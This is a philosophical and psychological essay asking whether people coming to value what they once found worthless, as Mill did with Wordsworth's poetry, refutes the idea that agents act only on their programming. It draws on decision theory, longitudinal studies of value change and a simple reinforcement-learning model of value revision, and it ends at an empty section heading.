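# Coming to value what once seemed worthless, and what it shows about fixed value systems

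## The argument from changed values and the terms it uses

People sometimes come to care, for its own sake, about something they once thought worthless. A woman who found gardens dull at twenty may grieve over a dead pear tree at fifty. Philosophers discuss such cases as changes in a person's values, while decision theorists, who study how agents choose, discuss them as changes in preference. The cases also come up in debates about agency in general, where some people think they disprove the view that an agent acts only on its "programming".

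The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) left an unusually full record of one such change in his *Autobiography*, which tells how a depression at the age of twenty led him indirectly to the poetry of William Wordsworth. His upbringing had not prepared him to think poetry important. His father had educated him as a follower of Jeremy Bentham, whose utilitarianism judges actions by what they do for human happiness. The Benthamites were known as enemies of poetry, partly because Bentham had said that all poetry is misrepresentation. Mill had not disliked poetry, he writes, but had been "theoretically indifferent" to it. Pope's *Essay on Man* stirred him even though he disagreed with every opinion in it. But he saw no use for poetry in educating the feelings, and he did not think the feelings needed much educating.

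John Stuart Mill wanted to reform the world and had staked his own happiness on it. In the autumn of 1826, in a dull mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about that instant. He realized that he would not, and the winter that followed was the worst of his life. He read all of Byron in the hope of feeling something, but it made him feel worse. A passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, about a boy who promises to take his dead father's place in the family, moved him to tears and began his recovery, though he relapsed several times. The crisis convinced him that the feelings need cultivation as well as the intellect, and he made this a central point of his ethics. In the autumn of 1828 he picked up Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity, expecting no relief from them. He had looked into the poet's long work *The Excursion* two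 or three years before and found little in it. The shorter poems suited him exactly, and in time the depression left him for good. He defended Wordsworth over two evenings at their debating society against his friend John Roebuck, a champion of Byron, and the friendship cooled afterward.

Cases like Mill's suggest an argument:

1. People come to value for its own sake what they once held worthless.
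2. An agent that acts only on its programming cannot gain a final value (something it values for its own sake) that the programming did not contain.
3. So people do not act only on their programming.

Strictly, the argument also needs to assume that the new value was not already in the programming in a dormant form. "Programming" can mean the values an agent begins with, the values it has when it acts, or everything in it that shapes its conduct, including whatever makes its values change. Whether step 2 is true depends on which meaning is used. In work on artificial agents, Totschnig (2019) similarly writes that an agent with a predetermined and immutable goal would not count as autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

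### Valuing, wanting and judging good

Valuing a thing is more than wanting it. Someone who wants a cigarette may not care about cigarettes, and may wish the want would go away. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, starts from an account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On that account, valuing something as more than a means requires believing that it is good or worthy, being prone to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as fitting, and tending to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. An opera lover, for example, thinks opera worthwhile, is miserable when bad weather cancels a performance, does not feel foolish for being miserable, and gives opera some priority in planning the week.

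Judging a thing good is also different from valuing it. A reader can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and have no emotional stake in them. This isn't irrational, because a person can judge any number of things good but has only limited time and feeling to give them.

Kubala argues that a person can also value something without judging it good. His example is an invented character called Rafael, who considers professional sport worthless. Rafael thinks that the athletes earn too much, that the fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and that the spectators are wasting their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players. Spain's goal in the final frustrates him, and he is not ashamed of his frustration. Yet he still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy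 pursuit.

Perhaps Rafael values only the buzz of the tournament. On Kubala's view, we can find out by seeing whether he keeps following football after the tournament ends. A defender of Scheffler might insist that Rafael must believe, at some level, that football is good. But the only evidence for this hidden belief would be his emotions and habits, so they would still come first in explaining what he values. That seems a good enough reason to leave the belief out of the definition. To value something, then, is to care about it in a lasting way, which means being disposed to have feelings about it and to treat it as a source of reasons, whatever one would say about its worth.

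This complicates step 1, because "held worthless" describes an opinion while "come to value" describes feelings and dispositions, and one can change without the other. If Mill had only concluded in 1828 that poetry was good for people, and had still been bored by it, he would have changed his mind without gaining a value. The more serious worry in his case is that he may already have valued poetry to some degree before his opinion changed, since Pope had moved him while his theory still attached no value to poetry.

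### Final values, preferences and utility

People value many things only for what they lead to. This derived value depends on a belief that the thing serves something else one values, and it ends when the belief does. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe a thing's final value as the value it has for its own sake. Kubala offers a test for telling the two apart. If we value a thing only as a means, we would give it up without any sense of loss once we could get the same benefits elsewhere. Someone may admit that other television shows would relax him more than the trashy one he follows, and still want to watch only that one.

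Final value is also not quite the same as intrinsic value. In the usage that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen trace to the philosopher G. E. Moore, intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties. A man might treasure a battered book for its own sake because it once got him through an illness. That history is not an internal property of the book, but he need not treasure the book as a means to anything.

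Decision theorists make a similar distinction in terms of preferences. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that compare two alternatives. On their account, preferring one means wanting it more than the other, and being indifferent means wanting them equally. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers where the agent is indifferent.

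Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* includes an example in which someone's sister has pneumonia. She will either live, which has a utility of 1, or die, which has a utility of 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action. Giving the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin.

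Now suppose the agent comes to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, so that the two probabilities swap. The agent will fight to keep the drug away from her. Its attitude to penicillin has reversed, but its utility function still assigns 1 to living and 0 to dying. The function never assigned a value to penicillin itself. Many apparent changes of value could likewise be changes in belief.

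In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, the preference for giving penicillin is derived. A preference is fundamental when none of the agent's other preferences, together with the agent's beliefs, justifies it. Fundamental preferences are decision theory's counterpart to final values. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that information can change them. They describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after receiving a letter with news of a loved one's death. The news changes the person without showing that parties were a poor means to some further end. So even if reading Wordsworth set off a change in what Mill valued, that does not prove the change was merely derived.

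Some philosophers doubt that there are any fundamental preferences. Richard Bradley says that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that justification has to stop somewhere, since a finite brain cannot store an endless chain of preferences, and a chain that loops back on itself seems circular. They add that people do stop. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to perfume, for example, can often say what caused the liking but not what justifies it. They acknowledge that the point about circles is disputable. But the argument from changed values mostly needs a distinction between changes that begin in someone's beliefs and changes that begin in their desires, and even a person who thinks that all preferences depend on one another can draw that distinction.

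### Three ways of holding a thing worthless

Some people hold a thing worthless only in the sense that they have never considered it, so they have no preference for or against it. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that it would be surprising if a viewer had a settled preference between every two films on a streaming service. A viewer who settles on an order adds preferences where there were none. Other people have considered the thing and are indifferent between having it and lacking it. Others despise it and would rather be without it. A utility function represents indifference by assigning equal numbers to having and lacking the thing, and contempt by assigning a lower number to having it. A thing the agent has never considered has no number at all. This is a difficulty for the theory, because the standard way of deriving a utility function from preferences assumes that the agent can rank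 every pair of alternatives.

A liking for a first mango is comparatively easy for a fixed value system to explain, because the person already liked sweet things and had not come across mangoes. Such a system may also be able to explain a change from contempt to love, which looks like the hardest case, because contempt often rests on beliefs. Rafael's did, and if someone like him learned that the fans were peaceable and the athletes poorly paid, his attitude might reverse without any change in his final values, just as the attitude to penicillin did. A change from indifference can be harder to explain when there is no mistaken belief behind it.

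Mill's initial indifference was more a matter of theory than of feeling. He had loved natural scenery all his life, and mountains had been his ideal of beauty since he visited the Pyrenees as a boy. He says this laid a foundation for his pleasure in Wordsworth, so it's not obvious how much of what he found in 1828 was new to him.

### What Mill gained

Mill may have acquired a new final value, or he may have found a new means to a happiness he had always wanted. His own wording supports both readings. If he only found a means, his case is not an instance of step 1, and the argument needs other examples.

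Much of Mill's account suggests that he came to value poetry as a means to happiness. He says he never wavered in the conviction that happiness is the end of life. By the time he read Wordsworth, he had already decided that his feelings needed cultivating and was becoming interested in whatever might help. He calls the poems a "medicine", and he learned from them that quiet contemplation holds a lasting happiness, which sounds like a discovery about where to find happiness. In the terms of the penicillin case, a probability went up and the utilities stayed the same. His quarrel with Roebuck supports the same reading. Roebuck loved poetry and painting and drew landscapes himself, but he would not accept, as Mill urged him to, that the arts had any value as aids in forming character.

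Other passages fit better with the idea that Mill gained a new final value. Mill had learned from his depression that people become happy only by fixing their minds on something other than their own happiness, and one of his examples is an art or pursuit "followed not as a means, but as itself an ideal end". Anyone who lived by that theory would need some final values besides happiness. Calling happiness the end of life does not rule out such values, since a person can judge conduct by the standard of happiness without aiming at it whenever he opens a book. This evidence is indirect, though, because Mill does not name poetry in the passage and places the theory before his reading of Wordsworth.

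Mill also says that he "long continued" to value Wordsworth less for the poet's merits than for what the poems had done for him. Such gratitude is compatible with either reading, as with the man and his battered book. But "long continued" implies that his reasons eventually changed. In Mill's own psychology, habit can turn a means into an end, so he could have valued the poems first as a remedy and later for their own sake.

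Mill could also have valued Wordsworth's poems both for themselves and for the happiness they brought him. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy for itself and also because it curbs corruption. One way to understand such a case is to ask whether the citizen would still prefer democracy if it did not curb corruption. For Mill, the question is whether he would have given up Wordsworth without regret if, years after his recovery, he had found another pursuit that did as much for his happiness. His choices alone could not settle this, because someone who reads for happiness may choose the same book as someone who reads for the poems themselves.

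## How far people's values change in adult life

Mill's case is one man's account of one change, so it can't show how common such changes are. Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked large groups of adults the same questions about their values every few years, and in Germany they have done so for more than two decades. Most use a model by Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people everywhere share ten basic values, because everyone has a body to look after, other people to get along with and a group whose survival matters to them. In his theory, people differ only in how important they consider each one.

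### Schwartz's ten values and their scores

Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, define the ten values roughly as follows:

| Value | What it concerns | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independence of thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, challenge and novelty | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | usually openness to change |
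| Achievement | personal success by society's standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | not harming others or breaking social expectations | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for cultural and religious customs | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
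| Universalism | tolerance, and concern for all people and for nature | self-transcendence |

Schwartz places the ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Someone who gives great weight to power will tend to give little to universalism. He uses "conservation" to mean keeping the social order as it is, and puts protecting nature under universalism.

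The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 terms, such as "social order" and "creativity". People rate each one from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), and researchers average the ratings of the terms that belong to each value. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) note in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that children and others who don't think easily in abstractions find this hard. A second questionnaire therefore describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will recognize it. Respondents say how closely they resemble each person.

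Some people rate everything high. To correct for this, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating across all the items from their score for each value. The corrected score measures how important a value is to the person relative to their other values, so it can change even when their attitude to that value hasn't. Suppose a woman rates conformity 5 and her average rating is also 5, giving her a corrected score of 0. Ten years later she still rates conformity 5, but her average has dropped to 4. Her corrected score is now 1, although she may care about conformity no more than before.

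### Rank order and averages

Researchers measure change over time in two main ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on two dates. It is high when those who rated a value above their peers the first time do so again, and a correlation of 1 means people's relative positions did not change. Mean-level change is the change in the group's average. The average can change without the rank order changing, and vice versa. If everyone came to rate security one point higher, the average would rise by a point but the rank order would stay the same. If half the group rose a point and the other half fell a point, the correlation would drop with no change in the average.

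Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications covering 25 samples of adults who had answered Schwartz's questions at least twice. They found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Average scores changed slightly, and rarely as theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

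Some individual studies report high stability. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times over eight years. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so the group's rank order became more stable as its members aged. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* used a different set of values and found that rank order over three years was nearly as stable as it is for personality traits.

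Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, 2016) followed a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. Older people gave more weight to conservation and self-transcendence, while younger people gave more to openness and self-enhancement.

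A difference in conservatism between older and younger New Zealanders doesn't show that people grow more conservative as they age, because the older group also grew up in a different world. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that the New Zealand participants gave conservation slightly less weight at the end of the three years than at the start. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) cites the same New Zealand study as finding a rise. Three years may be too short for the direction to be clear.

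### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Two longer studies used a Dutch internet panel drawn at random from the population register. Members rate 34 guiding principles, such as "a world at peace" and "an exciting life", from 1 to 7. Leijen and colleagues included only the 1,599 people who took part in every round from 2008 to 2020. They calculated how closely each person kept the same order of priorities over the twelve years, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation between the two. The average was 0.61 overall, 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest generation.

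In every generation, at least one person had a correlation of about −0.9 or lower, which means their values had almost completely reversed, with what had mattered most now mattering least. This could be the sort of transformation that step 1 of the argument needs. It could also come from someone misreading the direction of the scale in one of the two years, and there is no way to tell which from the correlation alone.

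Careless answers affect the figures in every study to some degree. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier work in which people's answers correlated at only about 0.75 after six weeks, too short a time for many people to change their values much. In the Dutch data, scores on the nine values that Leijen and colleagues measured had an average correlation of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If lasting change were responsible for the low figure after one year, the correlation should have fallen much further over the next eleven. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough correction, a stability of about 0.83 over twelve years, by treating all the disagreement within a single year as noise. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some people do change within a year, but the correction suggests that the Dutch respondents kept their rank order better than the raw correlations imply.

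Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel differently. They included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered the value questions at least once between 2008 and 2019. These 10,860 people answered 3.1 times on average. Smallenbroek and Stanciu stopped before the pandemic and allowed for unemployment and economic growth. They used the larger sample partly because people with strong social values may be more willing to stay in a panel for twelve years, which would distort results based only on those who stayed.

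In the study, universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over eleven years. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year and hedonism rose by 0.008, while conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no average change. Some of these averages combine opposite changes at different ages. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones, although psychologists usually expect both to matter more late in life.

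The two Dutch analyses agree that universalism tended to rise and stimulation to fall, but they disagree about some other values. Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction rose in the younger generations and that hedonism did not change. Most of the change they found was among millennials, whose stimulation scores fell by about half a point over the twelve years. The disagreement over hedonism matters less than it may seem to, because Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured hedonism with a single item, "a comfortable life", and people can want more comfort at sixty than at forty without valuing pleasure more.

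Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in their data lies within individuals rather than between them. That half includes the effects of bad moods and careless answers as well as any lasting change. Individuals' steady upward or downward trends accounted for only 1 to 2.5 percent of the variation.

### Two German panels

Smallenbroek and colleagues used two longer German studies. The first followed 242 people, most of them highly educated, who had joined or sympathized with the peace movement in their youth. They rated ten values on a nine-point scale from 1999, when they were about 28, until 2016 or 2017. Conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, which is surprising for people who had supported the peace movement. Self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41, and self-enhancement fell by a similar amount. Openness to change dipped from 4.76 to 4.58 when they were in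 their late thirties, then returned to its starting level. A study that ended at the dip would have reported a decline. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers and small children may have left no room for adventure, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

Since the activists were not typical Germans, Smallenbroek and colleagues repeated the exercise with 7,833 people of similar birth years from a survey of the general population. The survey ran from 1990, when the participants were about 21, to 2016, but only 22 percent of them gave answers spanning the whole period. On average, participants came to value self-enhancement less and conservation more. Most of this change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and the averages had largely levelled off by the late forties.

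The survey wasn't designed around Schwartz's theory. It measured conservation by asking two questions, how important it is to have a happy marriage or relationship and how important it is to have children. That makes the result less useful as evidence about tradition and social order but more useful for step 1, since a student who sees no point in having children may love her daughter more than anything at thirty-five. Among people without higher education, the average rating rose from 3.11 to 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Many people may have moved from "important" to "very important", but the average would have risen by the same amount if about one person in eight had moved from "not at all important" to "very important" and nobody else had moved. We can't tell from the published averages which happened, and only the second would give the argument many examples.

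Measuring values in broad categories can also hide change. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, in *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025), compared 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who filled in a 20-item questionnaire on the website of *Time* magazine. As Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age*, older people put more weight than younger ones on showing respect and less on behaving properly, although both count as conformity. The 20 separate items explained about 12 percent of the variation in people's ages, compared with about 4 percent for four broad groups of values. But each person answered only once, so the differences may be between generations rather than effects of aging.

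### Attempts to change values on purpose

Other psychologists have tried to change people's values in experiments. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Most participants were undergraduates, and most were women. More than half of the experiments tried only to make people care more about others. The experiments generally changed how participants rated their values, with small to medium effects.

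In one experiment, Gregory Maio and colleagues asked 175 students to rank their values and then showed them a made-up ranking that supposedly came from their peers. The students read a short essay in favour of whichever values topped the made-up ranking and wrote about why their peers might think them important. Afterwards, they rated those values higher than before and the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle lower.

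Very few of the experimenters checked whether such effects last. Sharon Arieli and colleagues in Israel designed a half-hour session to do with helping others. Students read about its benefits, ticked off kind acts that people often perform, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence is important. A control group did similar exercises about personality. The session raised self-transcendence by about half a standard deviation. In a separate experiment with 58 students, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations remained after four weeks.

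The longest follow-up in the review came three months after an experiment in Japan with 140 female students. Half of them imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value on a list, and the other half were a control group. Importance ratings rose at first, but after three months the rise persisted only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that official rhetoric in Japan, which stressed justice and order at the time, helped sustain the rise for the last two.

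A person who has just written an essay in praise of kindness will have kindness on her mind when the questionnaire arrives. The immediate effects may therefore be changes in attention rather than in what anyone cares about. Arieli's four-week result is harder to dismiss in this way. But it is a result about making students care somewhat more for something they already thought good, and Russo and colleagues warn that journals may have left failed experiments unpublished. (The largest effects in the review come from a simulated space mission that confined participants for 180 days, but there were only four participants and no control group.)

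### Whether people see the change coming

People may be poor judges of how much they change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published *The End of History Illusion*, a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked people how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every stage of adult life, people believed they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people wrongly think they have already become the person they will remain.

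For values, they measured the size of the gap between two ratings and ignored its direction, which could produce the same pattern without any illusion. Suppose that over ten years everyone's rating of tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by one point. Each person truthfully reports a past change of one point, but their best single guess about the future is their present rating. The average remembered change is then 1 and the average predicted change is 0, although nobody has made a mistake. A direct question avoids this problem. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, participants rated ten values for two dates in the usual way, but they also rated how much their values had changed or would change on a scale from 1 to 7, so someone who expected a large change without knowing its direction could answer 6.

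People who expect to stay the same may also sometimes be right. Adults aged 18 to 40 in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* thought they had grown more open and outgoing over the past ten years and expected no further change in either trait. Studies of personality over the lifespan roughly agree, finding that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age.

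More recent evidence does suggest that people underestimate some kinds of change, though it concerns personality traits rather than values. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. They thought the five main personality traits change less than nearly everything else on the list, which included health and self-esteem. Wright and colleagues then examined eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that the traits changed about as much as the other characteristics, and often more. This method doesn't depend on memory. But the Americans were judging people in general, so the study doesn't show whether they underestimate change in themselves.

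### From low priority to worthless

Even if values change more than people expect, the argument depends on people acquiring final values they entirely lacked. Russo and colleagues point out that, on Schwartz's theory, people find even their lowest-ranked value fairly desirable. A woman who moves security from eighth place to third, and stimulation from third to eighth, has reordered things she valued all along. She may still be willing to trade one for the other on the same terms, and rank security higher only because she now has a baby and safety is more often at stake. So the surveys are good evidence that priorities shift slowly in adult life, but rather weak evidence that people acquire new final values.

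The surveys can also miss the changes the argument is about. A man who takes up birdwatching at fifty, having always thought it ridiculous, may give the same answers about universalism and stimulation as before, because the ten values are too general to capture what he has come to value. The bottom of Schwartz's scale would be more helpful, since it lets people rate something as unimportant to them or opposed to their values. A researcher could count the people who start there and later rate the same thing 6 or 7, which an average doesn't show.

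Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess describe in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997) how something a person once treated as morally neutral can become a moral matter, a process they call moralization. They compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods. These are signs of valuing in the sense used here, because they involve feelings and reasons as well as a judgment about meat.

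Someone who used to eat chicken without a thought for the animal and now refuses to may have come to value the chicken's life for its own sake, which would be an instance of step 1. Or her final values may have stayed the same while her beliefs changed, as in the penicillin case. Perhaps she was always against causing needless suffering and then learned how farmers keep chickens. One way to tell is to ask how she would feel about eating a chicken that had lived well and died painlessly. If she wouldn't object, her refusal probably comes from her concern about suffering. If she would still object, she may have come to value the animal's life itself, although she could also still feel disgust out of habit after the reason for it had gone.

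Most evidence about conversions of this kind comes from people describing, after the change, what they were like before it. Such reports can show what a person feels now and what she takes her reasons to be, and friends can often confirm when she gave up meat. They are much less reliable about how little she cared beforehand, which is the "once held worthless" half of step 1. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that how people believe their motivations have developed can differ substantially from how they actually developed. A convert may exaggerate her former indifference because it makes a better story, or forget an early unease that never affected what she ate. Mill's account has the same weakness, since he wrote it some twenty-five years after he first read Wordsworth's shorter poems. Better evidence would come from asking a large group of meat-eaters what they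 feel about animals, waiting several years, and then comparing the early answers of those who became vegetarians with what they now remember having felt.

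## Values at one moment and their development over time

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that an agent that acts only on its programming cannot gain a final value the programming did not contain. Some notation helps to show when this is true. Let V(t) be the agent's values at time t, so that V(0) is the values it begins with. Let B(t) be its beliefs at that time, and E(t) what it experiences then. Two formulas describe the agent:

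action at t = F(V(t), B(t))

V(t + 1) = R(V(t), E(t))

The formula for action concerns a single moment. F is whatever turns the agent's values and beliefs at t into what it does at t. The formula for V(t + 1) concerns the step from one moment to the next. R, the agent's revision rule, is whatever in the agent determines how its values change in response to experience. If an agent's values never change, R gives back the same values whatever the experience.

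An agent need not know its revision rule or try to follow it. In a paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing (1950) distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People can be conscious of their rules of conduct and decide to act on them. A revision rule is more like a law of behaviour.

The three meanings of "programming" can now be put in symbols:

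| Reading | What "programming" means | What acting only on it requires | Does value change refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-values | V(0) | V(t) = V(0) for all t | Yes |
| Current-values | V(t) | Every action comes from the values the agent has at that moment | No |
| Whole-system | V(0), F, R and anything else in the agent that shapes its conduct | Values change only as R determines | No |

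Step 2 is true on the starting-values reading. An agent that acts only on V(0) never acts on a value it acquired later, so one real case of someone acting for the sake of something she once thought worthless shows that people are not such agents. But few would have said that they were, since it would mean that a forty-year-old acts only on the values she had as a baby.

Step 2 is false on the current-values reading. Mill opened Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity, which he already had, and reading them changed him. Each of his actions along the way could have come from values he held at the time, even if he ended up with one he had lacked at the start.

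Step 2 is also false on the whole-system reading, because a revision rule can produce a value that V(0) did not include. The step could be rescued by counting a value as "contained" in the programming whenever the programming could ever produce it, but then every value a person acquires was there from the start, and the argument must give up its assumption that the new value was not already present in a dormant form. The argument sounds stronger than it is because people accept step 2 with starting values in mind, then take the conclusion to deny that anything in a person's make-up determines what she does.

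### What a desire explains

The best-known philosophical account of the formula for action is the Humean theory of motivation, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) gave an influential modern defence of it. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) quotes the formulation from Smith's later book *The Moral Problem*, on which a person has a motivating reason to do something at a given time if and only if, at that time, she desires some outcome, believes that doing the thing would bring it about, and puts the desire and the belief together in her mind. A man may want coffee and know that there is a café downstairs, but he won't go down until he connects the two.

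Motivating reasons explain an action whether or not they justify it. Smith (2004) gives the example of a cat that meows at the door in the morning because she is hungry and wants food.

On the Humean theory, a person's reason for acting at a given time is made up of a desire and a belief she has at that time. Suppose a woman walks to a bookshop on Saturday because she wants a book of poems and believes the shop sells them. The explanation of her walk is the same whether she has loved poetry since childhood, picked it up from a boyfriend last month, or woke up loving it after a blow to the head. Her history explains why she has the desire, while the Humean theory concerns how the desire motivates her once she has it. As Sinhababu notes, Smith "places no restrictions on how the desires themselves are generated".

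Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, which adds the principle that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Smith denies this principle. But it restricts only reasoning, so desires can still change in other ways, as when bad news destroys an outgoing person's taste for company. Even the stronger theory is therefore compatible with a great deal of change in V(t).

Some philosophers reject the Humean theory. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's paper, contends that his arguments do not settle the dispute in the Humeans' favour. If the theory is false, people sometimes act without any desire that explains what they do, which would be a problem for the current-values reading. But that problem would arise from what happens at the moment of action, so someone whose values had never changed could provide the counterexample just as well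 as Mill.

### Twins with the same starting values

A simple example shows how two people can begin with the same values and the same revision rule and end up with different values. Identical twins both value chess at 6 and poetry at 0. A teacher makes one of them read four poems, and the other reads none. Each poem gives the reader a felt reward of 10, and each reading moves the value she puts on poetry a quarter of the way from where it is towards that reward:

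new value = old value + ¼ × (10 − old value)

The first poem raises the value she puts on poetry from 0 to 2.5. The gap is now 7.5, so the second poem adds about 1.9 and takes her to 4.4. The third takes her to 5.8 and the fourth to 6.8. A game of chess always feels worth 6 to both girls, so the value they put on chess doesn't change. The twin who read the poems now prefers poetry to chess, and her sister still prefers chess.

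This is path dependence. The twins have the same V(0) and R, so the difference between them comes from E(t), which depended on a teacher. A small difference in experience could also have had a lasting effect. If the reader had stopped after three poems, she would still have preferred chess by 6 to 5.8. If she always did what she valued most, she would then have gone back to chess and never read the fourth poem.

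The formula simplifies one from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent improves its choices through trial and reward. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the full formula, which belongs to a method called Q-learning. After each action, the agent adjusts the number it attaches to that action in that situation, based on the reward it has just received and the best it expects from its next action, discounted because it comes later. The twins' version leaves out the next action. In Q-learning the agent usually takes the action with the highest number but occasionally picks one at random. Like the twin's teacher, these random choices get the agent to try things it doesn't yet value highly.

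### Whether the reward was the fixed value all along

One could object that the twins are not an example of value change. In Q-learning, the estimate of reward changes while the reward itself stays the same. Aronowitz loosely matches the reward with intrinsic value and the estimate with instrumental value. So perhaps the twin wanted felt reward all along, and the teacher only helped her discover that poems supply it. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker explain changes of taste in general without any change in basic preferences.

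In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) considers the same objection using an invented character, Garry, who comes to love poetry. Someone might say that Garry always valued pleasure and has learned a better way to get it. Ammann replies that we can always invent a more general value that stays fixed while the less general ones change. For example, Garry's liking for chocolate can be explained by his liking for tasty food, and that by his liking for pleasure. She thinks an explanation that fits every possible change explains nothing, since knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will get into jazz.

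Her complaint doesn't apply to every explanation of this kind. In another of her examples, someone values a yellow box because it has chocolates in it and loses interest when they are gone. Explaining this by a more general value lets us make a prediction we can check: interest in the box should return when someone refills it. Explaining Garry's love of poetry by pleasure could be just as good if we could measure his pleasure apart from his choices. As the twins' example stands, the objection is fair. Without her knowing it, each poem would have given the girl a reward of 10 before she ever opened the book.

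Suppose instead that the reward depends on what she has read before. The first poem gives her a reward of only 2, because she can't yet follow it, and each poem she reads raises the reward from the next by 2, up to a maximum of 10. The value she puts on poetry now rises from 0 to 0.5, 1.4, 2.5, 3.9, 5.4 and 6.6, passing chess after the sixth poem instead of the fourth. At the beginning, no poem would have given her as much reward as a game of chess, so her reading has made poems more rewarding to her rather than only showing her how rewarding they already were.

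A defender of the objection can reply that both twins have had the same unchanging function since birth, which gives the reward for every activity after every possible past. That is true, but this function is part of what determines how their values change. Its constancy supports the whole-system reading without showing that the girl who loves poetry has the same final values as before.

A reward can change what an agent does without being something the agent wants. This counts against a reply the defender can still make, that she wanted felt reward all along, wherever it came from. Turing described a machine in which a reward signal makes it more likely to repeat whatever led up to the signal, while a punishment signal makes repetition less likely. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. They also don't presuppose a desire for reward, since the signal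 could alter the machine without the machine ever taking steps to get the signal.

To distinguish the two possibilities, we could tell the chess-playing twin what would happen if she read the poems. Someone who wanted only felt reward would put up with the first two poems, which are less rewarding than a game of chess, to have a more rewarding hobby for the rest of her life. She would also take a pill that made her adore jigsaw puzzles and forget about chess. If the twin refused the pill because she cares about chess, felt reward would not be her only final value. The defender might answer that the thought of losing chess is itself unpleasant. But a person who cared only about how her life felt would accept a minute of unpleasantness for years of bliss with jigsaws.

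### Turing on rules that change

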